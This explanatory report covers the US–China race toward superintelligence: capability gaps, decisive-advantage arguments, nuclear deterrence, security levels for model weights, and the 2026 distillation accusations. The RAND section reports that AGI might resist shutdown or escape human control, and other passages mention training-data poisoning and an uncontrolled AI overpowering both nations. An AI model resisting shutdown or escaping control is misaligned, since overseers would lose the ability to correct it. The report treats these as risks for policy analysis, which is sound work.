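# US national security measures for the superintelligence race, and how the race with China could end

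## What the superintelligence race is and where the two countries stand

The superintelligence race is the competition between the United States and China, and among the companies inside each country, to build artificial intelligence (AI) vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and the design of further AI systems. Nobody has built superintelligence, and researchers disagree about how soon anyone could. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the nearer milestone, an AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. GPT-4 was one when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

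In September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration now uses the phrase for advanced AI in general, so an American official who mentions super intelligence may well mean products already on sale. The one-word spelling, "superintelligence", keeps its older and stricter meaning.

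### How developers train a model, and why a copied file is a copied model

A current AI model is an enormous mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions or even trillions of numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. After trillions of such adjustments, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then usually add a stage in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or code, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts.

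Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A company with more compute can train a larger model on more data, serve more customers, and run more experiments in search of better methods. The capacity to run experiments matters more as AI systems take over parts of the research.

Still, a model trained with much less compute can perform nearly as well as a leading one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the capabilities of AI models, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, under a tenth as much. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, so the ratio is rough. The two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's general index of capability.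 A developer who comes second can use methods that have improved in the meantime and can learn from the leader's model, most directly through distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies the file gets the model with all its abilities, without paying for the data, the chips or the failed experiments. They still need chips to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

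Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and that the developer cannot recall the copies. The leading American models are mostly closed and many of the best Chinese ones are open, so people often use comparisons of open and closed models as a stand-in, though an imperfect one, for comparing China with the United States.

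### The leading models

In late November 2026 the strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic had launched on 9 November. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply to use the same underlying model, under the name Mythos, for cybersecurity or biomedical work without the strong safeguards that Fable has in those fields.

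AI development is less concentrated in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model first convinced many Americans that China had caught up, began as a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, maker of the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. The technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance have their own model families, as does Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that China would remain at the frontier even if any one of its companies failed. Having so many developers also spreads a limited supply of chips across rival projects, a drawback he gives less attention.

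### The gap in months

An eighteen-point gap on an index means little to a policymaker, so analysts prefer to measure the gap in time. They estimate how long ago the best American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today.

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

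A different, more widely circulated Epoch AI estimate is that open models trail closed ones by about four months, but two other calculations put the gap at six months and almost seven. For the four-month estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader had not been significantly better. This test was generous to open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times on resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in as few as 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points represent almost seven months of progress.

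The figure also does not compare countries. The top open models in those months were Chinese, but the calculation leaves out any stronger closed model that a Chinese company might have and whatever American companies had built but not released. Epoch expects its estimate to be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best work.

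AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for hacking skills. It tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and on simulated company networks where an attack takes dozens of steps. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched American models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so these results suggest that open models had narrowed the gap. AISI cautions that the result doesn't support conclusions about other abilities, that it did not tune the open models for peak performance, and that the simulated networks had no defenders.

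AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Kimi K3 provided early evidence in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts at writing exploits, it never achieved full control of a target program, while the American models managed 20. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still a long way behind the American models. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the open models' lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. That figure measures how long open models took to reach an earlier level of ability, and it may be a poor guide to how soon they will match the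 next jump.

The largest measured lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. In May 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, to be about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own test results suggested two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, and they scored 97% and 100% on a public mathematics competition. The gap was much wider on two tests whose questions are not public. DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built, and they scored 46% and 79% on an abstract-reasoning test. A developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI says that it committed to its set of tests before seeing any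 results, which would limit its ability to favour American models, and the pattern fits what Epoch reports about private benchmarks.

Some sources claim that hardly any gap exists. Stanford University's AI Index report said in April 2026 that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These figures need not contradict the others, since a small percentage lead can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch's index, an eight-point gap is only about 5% of the leader's score but represents more than half a year of work.

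The best-supported estimate of China's lag in general ability is six to eight months as of mid-2026. It is less certain whether the lag has grown since. The November standings look worse for China than the summer ones, but Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two. Tom's Hardware writes of a coming nine-month gap, but this is a projection based on tighter American rules on chips and distillation, not a measurement. The same article describes Epoch's six-to-seven-month result as a gap in "intelligence," although that result covered only cyber tasks.

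### Is Beijing running the same race?

Many Americans in this debate assume that both countries have the same goal. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, which quotes him in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, would itself accept a slowdown to make AI safe. Sacks's argument is somewhat weaker if Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals.

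China's published plans give some support to each reading. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 focus mostly on using AI, and call for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Neither document sets a date for AGI or superintelligence.

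More recent records also point towards use. In The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, which found evidence that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy across manufacturing. Distillation produces small models with selected skills, which suit a production line but would be an odd route to superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing also told its AI companies to hold off buying an advanced American chip after Washington had approved the sale, to protect China's own chip industry. Beijing would probably have let them buy the chips if it believed the next few months would decide the course of the century.

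Several analysts share this view. Gul writes that the United States makes moonshot attempts at AGI while China focuses more on practical applications. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees the race as a contest over markets. *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, relays his argument from Bloomberg that China is spreading cheap models through the developing world, and that the United States could keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the globe.

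Former US Senator Kyrsten Sinema has said that China "is doing everything it can to dominate AI globally". Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, quotes her in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) but takes a more measured view. He calls China an "aggressive fast follower" that stays within months of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. He doubts that either country will pull far ahead, and he thinks the spread of Chinese models abroad, with the Communist Party's values built in, is the more important contest.

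Some Chinese companies, like OpenAI, say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the goal. Alibaba is not the Chinese state, but the state lets it pursue that goal, and the research that produces general-purpose models for factories today might later lead to superintelligence.

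The evidence suggests that Beijing's declared policy is to spread AI through the economy while staying close behind the American frontier. It does not show that Beijing has ruled out superintelligence, and public documents would not reveal a secret programme or a change of mind. A country that is following closely can also start racing quickly, particularly if its leaders come to believe that the United States is about to gain a capability they cannot do without.

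### Four American positions

American strategists have proposed four broad responses. The first is to keep a lead by guarding the models, denying China the best chips and building faster at home, and to use the margin to win or to buy time for safety work. The second is a national project led or directed by the US government, often modelled on the Manhattan Project. The third is to deter any bid for dominance, on the assumption that each power can disable the other's AI project and would do so rather than submit. The best-known version is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The fourth is an agreement under which both countries stop short of superintelligence and each can check that the other has stopped. Some people combine these positions. Those who hope for an agreement may still want tight chip controls in the meantime, as may supporters of deterrence.

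## Would the first country to build superintelligence gain a decisive advantage?

Most of the measures in this debate are based on the idea that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Strategists call this a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, including nuclear powers. If no such advantage is available, a country that came second by a few months would lose money and influence but not its independence, and the case for a crash programme, or for sabotaging a rival's, would be much weaker.

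Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. In his account, AI systems take over AI research, which speeds up progress and soon produces superintelligence. The superintelligence then does decades of weapons research in a few years and drives an economic boom. A country that starts this process slightly earlier ends up so far ahead that it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He thinks a few months could plausibly be enough, but only if AI progress accelerates very rapidly.

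### How a six-month lead can grow

Suppose the United States automates AI research six months before China does, which is close to the gap between the two countries' models today, and that automation makes research ten times faster. In those six months, American developers make as much progress as they would have made in five years at the old pace. China then automates its own research, runs it at the same speed, and reaches every milestone six months after the United States, so it remains behind by five years' worth of progress at the old pace. If automation makes research only three times faster, the gap is 18 months' worth.

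Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the result:

| What happens to research | China's lag after 6 months | China's lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at the old pace | 6 | 6 |
| It becomes three times faster | 18 | 18 |
| It becomes ten times faster | 60 | 60 |
| It becomes ten times faster, but the speed halves each month until it is back to the old pace | 21 | 6 |
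| It becomes ten times faster, but China copies the American model after three months and does research at half the American speed | 15 | 45 |

(The lags are in months of progress at the old pace.)

The fourth row shows diminishing returns. Automated researchers find the easy improvements first, so the burst of American progress fades. China then has its own burst while American research is back at its ordinary pace, and within a year the gap is no larger than it was at the start. The United States would have had only a short time to use its superiority before losing it.

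In the last row, theft closes the gap completely on the day it happens. The gap opens again only because China has fewer chips and cannot get as much research out of the same model. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS lists China's shortage of computing power as a reason why stolen models might not make it competitive. The outcome depends on how much more capable one side's AI is than the other's, and Delaney also points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that no single threshold guarantees victory to whoever crosses it a week early.

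### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra researchers or chips. Below that strength AI still helps, but improvements become harder to find faster than better AI makes them easier, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people and computing power. The condition is:

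return to research × research gained per point of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast companies increase their research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The capability gained from better algorithms is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index increases research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

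The paper estimates that each point has actually added about 9% to engineers' productivity. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points on the index since February 2025, and 9% compounded 16 times is roughly a factor of four. To meet the condition, those 16 points would have had to make the engineers about ten times as productive.

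The survey is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely overstates the effect, so the true figure may be well under 9%. But the threshold is also uncertain. It relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of ten times. If the 2026 estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The calculation is modest evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because AI's contribution to research appears to be rising.

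The companies' own measures are all rising, though none directly measures how fast research is going. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the models, but OpenAI hasn't said how small the share was to begin with. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers more widely, and they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

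Writing code faster may not speed up research by as much, partly because human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people still have to do a fifth of the original work at the original speed, the whole process can go at most five times faster, however quickly Claude does the rest. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work. Anthropic has sketched three futures: progress stalls, AI multiplies what people can do while they keep directing it, or AI improves itself without them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees itself in the second.

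Computing power could be a tighter limit on AI research than human labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Nobody knows how far smarter researchers can make up for fewer experiments, and the one study that tried to measure this was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then hits a ceiling. For example, software that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its speed.

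Forecasters disagree about how likely even the slower case in the table is. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark has seen more recent evidence, but his company sells the technology. A lead can also grow without a self-sustaining loop, since the leader still gets its 18 months if AI makes research three times faster and the acceleration stops there.

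### From faster research to military power

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had months to dig in. The American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of a year or two could create a similar gap in technology.

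The comparison holds only if military technology speeds up as much as AI research does. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, where a program can test an idea in hours. A new missile needs factories, materials and flight tests, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to advance quickly in narrow fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in every field at once. Narrow progress could still produce a dangerous hacking tool long before it produced a new air force. Iraq also differed from China in having no nuclear weapons.

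The economic boom is harder to foresee. Aschenbrenner thinks that automated factories could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey does little to refute Aschenbrenner, since today's AI is not superintelligence, but it shows that businesses can take years to get much out of a technology that already works.

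Events since 2024 have supported the early steps of his argument better than the later ones. AI companies have automated much of their programming, as he expected. He also expected American algorithms to give the US as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger, unless poor security let China steal them. But Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones while using far less computing power. American secrets may have leaked, but published research and distillation could also explain the small gap. He predicted an extraordinary Chinese effort once Beijing understood what was at stake, but the public record so far mostly shows a policy of spreading AI through the economy. His claim that a lead of months could decide a war remains untested because nobody has built superintelligence.

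### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy much of the attacker. As long as China has this ability, even a vastly stronger United States would run an enormous risk by threatening China's government or territory. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares this to Russia in an interview with 80,000 Hours: the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but American leaders still hold back because Russia could retaliate. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI will probably not eliminate the second strike.

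Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage by the mid-2030s. In his view, a disarming attack has always been possible in principle but has cost too much. During the Cold War, an interceptor cost far more than the missile it was meant to stop, so adding missiles was always cheaper than defending against them. If AI cut the price of the leading country's interceptors from, say, $10 million to $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack.

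Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Pimpale proposes finding them with large constellations of radar satellites, which can detect surface wakes, and laser satellites, which can see down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Winter-Levy replies that defenders can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and keep their boats close to home behind their own sensor networks. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be enough to ruin the attack. The US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, but never good enough to try a disarming strike.

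Mobile missile launchers are more exposed, because AI is good at picking out trucks in satellite images. An AI system could shrink the area that the attacker has to search and bomb. But the defender doesn't need equally good AI to use some cheap, simple countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down the satellites.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. It has less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of cheap interceptors stationed in orbit. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered in other ways, such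 as by an underwater drone or by smuggling it into a port.

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks hacking nuclear command systems is the most plausible way for AI to matter, and also the hardest to assess. States can isolate these systems from outside networks, duplicate them on different software, and bury command posts 700 metres underground. Some have also prepared for losing them. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander to fire if the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead. The attacker also couldn't test the attack on the real network, since that might look like the start of a war.

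Pimpale's cost estimates need more support than he gives them. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by automating office and engineering work, and cites two rocket companies' accounts as evidence. Those companies spend between 31% and 51% of their money on production and launches, including welding, materials and parts. Even if AI eliminated all their other costs, their rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But he doesn't show that AI could eliminate most production and launch costs, which a tenfold reduction would require.

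The disagreement is largely about how much time China would have to respond. The satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build, and China would see many of them being deployed. If it were only six months behind in AI, it would soon have the design tools that the United States had when construction began. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have always had time to protect their retaliatory forces because technology advanced slowly, and that automated military research could eliminate that time. Lalwani accepts that a very fast acceleration could change her conclusion. But the president would still have to trust an AI system to have located every Chinese warhead, and millions of Americans could die if it were wrong.

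A decisive advantage would also have to hold against Russia and every other nuclear state. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines it as the ability to disable all of their arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A lead of months is very probably too short to gain that ability, unless AI progress becomes much faster than anything yet measured and weapons production speeds up with it. A lead of several years would be far more dangerous. A smaller advantage could still let the leader win a conventional war or cripple a rival's computer networks, without making it safe to threaten that rival's survival.

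### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, take a broader view of the dangers. In Senate testimony drawn from their paper, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, sets out what AGI could do:

- AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's ability to strike back through its own networks.
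- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, by changing how armies hide, find targets and make decisions.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own and resist attempts to shut it down.
- The race to build it might itself cause a war.

Being first brings a clear advantage only if superintelligence produces a wonder weapon. If the shift is gradual, Mitre says, the history of military innovation suggests that countries that adopt a technology well tend to do better than those that invent it. A country could build superintelligence a few months after its rival and still gain more from it, if its armed forces and industry put it to use sooner. RAND (2026) similarly describes the competition as a pentathlon in which the race to develop AGI is one of five events. The others include races to gain military power from AI and to adopt it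 across the economy.

Whichever country wins, its AI could escape human control or help amateurs build weapons, and hurrying could make both dangers worse. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that progress on one problem may aggravate another. For example, if the United States skipped safety tests to reach a wonder weapon first, it would raise the risk of losing control of its own system. Aschenbrenner instead sees the danger of losing control as one reason to seek a long lead, which would let the United States slow down, perhaps for six months, at the most hazardous stage. That only works if the government uses its lead for safety, and a government that believes a few months could decide everything will be reluctant to slow down.

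War could break out even if superintelligence would not give the first country a decisive advantage, because governments act on what they expect AI to do. Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. This estimate is his own judgement, and it partly reflects the possibility that an uncontrolled AI would overpower both countries. Chinese leaders who expected to lose that power could decide to attack the American project while they still had the means, even if their submarines would have kept them safe.

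## Protecting AI models and research secrets from theft

A six-month lead gives the United States little advantage if China can copy American work. Chinese intelligence services could steal a model's weights or the research methods that produced it. Chinese developers can also distil an American model by training their own on its answers, which doesn't require a break-in.

A thief with enough chips can use stolen model weights immediately. The weights lose value as the developer builds better models, unless the stolen model is good enough at AI research to help build its successor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a company close to automating its research as a main case for the strictest protection.

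Research methods stay valuable for longer than model weights because a thief can use them in every later model. They are also harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method can sit in source code, a chat message or a researcher's memory, and that a few lines of code or a brief conversation may be enough to give it away. By contrast, a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte.

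Distillation usually yields the least. The copier gets an imitation of selected skills and still has to build a capable model to teach.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report based partly on interviews with 31 experts. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

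| Level | Attacker | The attacker's rough resources | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption, logs, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Few copies, few people with access, monitoring for insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
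| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as wiretaps | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

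The most capable states can run over 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. To steal a model from a company at SL4, China would therefore have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it would probably do for a model close to superintelligence.

Attackers can still get into an isolated network. Experts surveyed by Nevo and colleagues gave a top-priority state operation a 60–80% chance of getting digital access to one, compared with 20–40% for an ordinary state operation. The intruder would then have to find the model weights and get them out of the network, but a bribed insider could help. The experts rated bribery over 80% likely to help a top-priority operation against a company with basic defences.

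Hardware limits on how fast data can leave a system are meant to work even after other defences have failed. If a device let only 100 kilobytes a second leave the system that holds a model's weights, roughly 17,000 words of text could still pass through every second, but copying a terabyte of weights would take almost four months. Some experts thought these limits would prevent theft with little downside, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

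RAND's scores and safeguards are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. According to RAND, some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Part of the problem is that companies do not know what they are defending against. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. Intelligence agencies could warn companies about methods that no commercial security product is designed to stop, and can investigate employees in ways private employers cannot.

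### How secure the laboratories are

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading American developers probably operate at around SL3, which would mean they could stop criminal gangs and most rogue employees but not a determined state. The article is an outside assessment, not an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), whose contributors come from over 20 universities and institutes, warns that outsiders have no reliable way to check developers' security claims.

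According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. They claimed that their security would stop extremists from stealing the weights. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and according to the same analysis, it was not on track to do so before AI greatly accelerated AI research. DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4, and OpenAI had not yet written its security standard. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its current commitments may differ.

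A reported breach in April 2026 shows how a company can lose control of who can use its model without a sophisticated attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Such access lets people use a model but does not give them its weights.

The industry is preparing for SL5, though perhaps too slowly. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a non-profit task force whose contributors include OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, developers could have the models that most need protecting before they can reach SL5.

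### What stronger protection would involve

Under the draft standard, AI researchers would work in buildings like those where American intelligence staff handle secrets, on a network with no outside connections. The model weights would be kept in separate enclaves inside that network, which would run only code that the company had tested and signed. Anyone entering a protected area unescorted would need the highest of five levels of vetting, and nobody could work there alone. Vetting would range from basic background checks to interviews with employees and their references, and the most trusted staff would accept intensive monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. The task force calls this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but doesn't say whether a private version is good enough.

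Companies would also have to inspect equipment from suppliers for tampering and counterfeit parts, and screen outside data for text planted to corrupt a model in training. Nobody can reliably detect such text when a skilled attacker has written it. Chips are another weakness. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers generally do not design commercial AI chips to resist physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add better protection, so AI companies have to ask for it long before they need it.

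Research methods need a different defence because they do not stay in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, where each researcher learns only what their work requires, so that a single spy cannot reveal the whole method. The strictest versions would also restrict remote work, travel and communication.

### Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI

Aschenbrenner proposed many of these measures in 2024. He wanted isolated data centres with military-grade guards, security clearances for researchers, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. In the short run he worried most about the theft of research methods, because he expected American companies to leak the main breakthroughs behind AGI within a year or two unless they improved their security.

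Harris and Harris (2025) of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. They are more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner, who wants to protect a large American lead. They argue that the United States has no lead until its laboratories are secure, because the Chinese government may learn of a breakthrough before the US government does.

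Harris and Harris also give more weight to hardware. American data centres rely on Chinese-made components that Beijing could use for spying or sabotage, and replacing the suppliers would take years, so they want a new data centre with security built in from the start. Like Aschenbrenner, they see poor security as a reason for a national project.

The evidence for Harris and Harris's most alarming claims is hard to check. Unnamed insiders told them that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and Gladstone has redacted parts of the report. The public cases are less dramatic. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to reach customers' data. Major state operations rarely come to light, so the absence of a public case of stolen frontier weights proves little. But if Chinese developers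 had regularly obtained and used American weights, their models would probably not trail by six to eight months. Chinese intelligence plausibly has sources in the laboratories, but the claim of regular weight theft remains unproven. Harris and Harris report that most laboratories had improved their security somewhat since Gladstone's first investigation.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

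A developer who distils a stronger model into a weaker one can collect its written reasoning as well as its final answers, which teaches the weaker model how to work through a problem. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, then reinforce those that earn good grades.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs to train their own models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half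 its requests to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic holds most of the evidence and competes with the three companies it accused.

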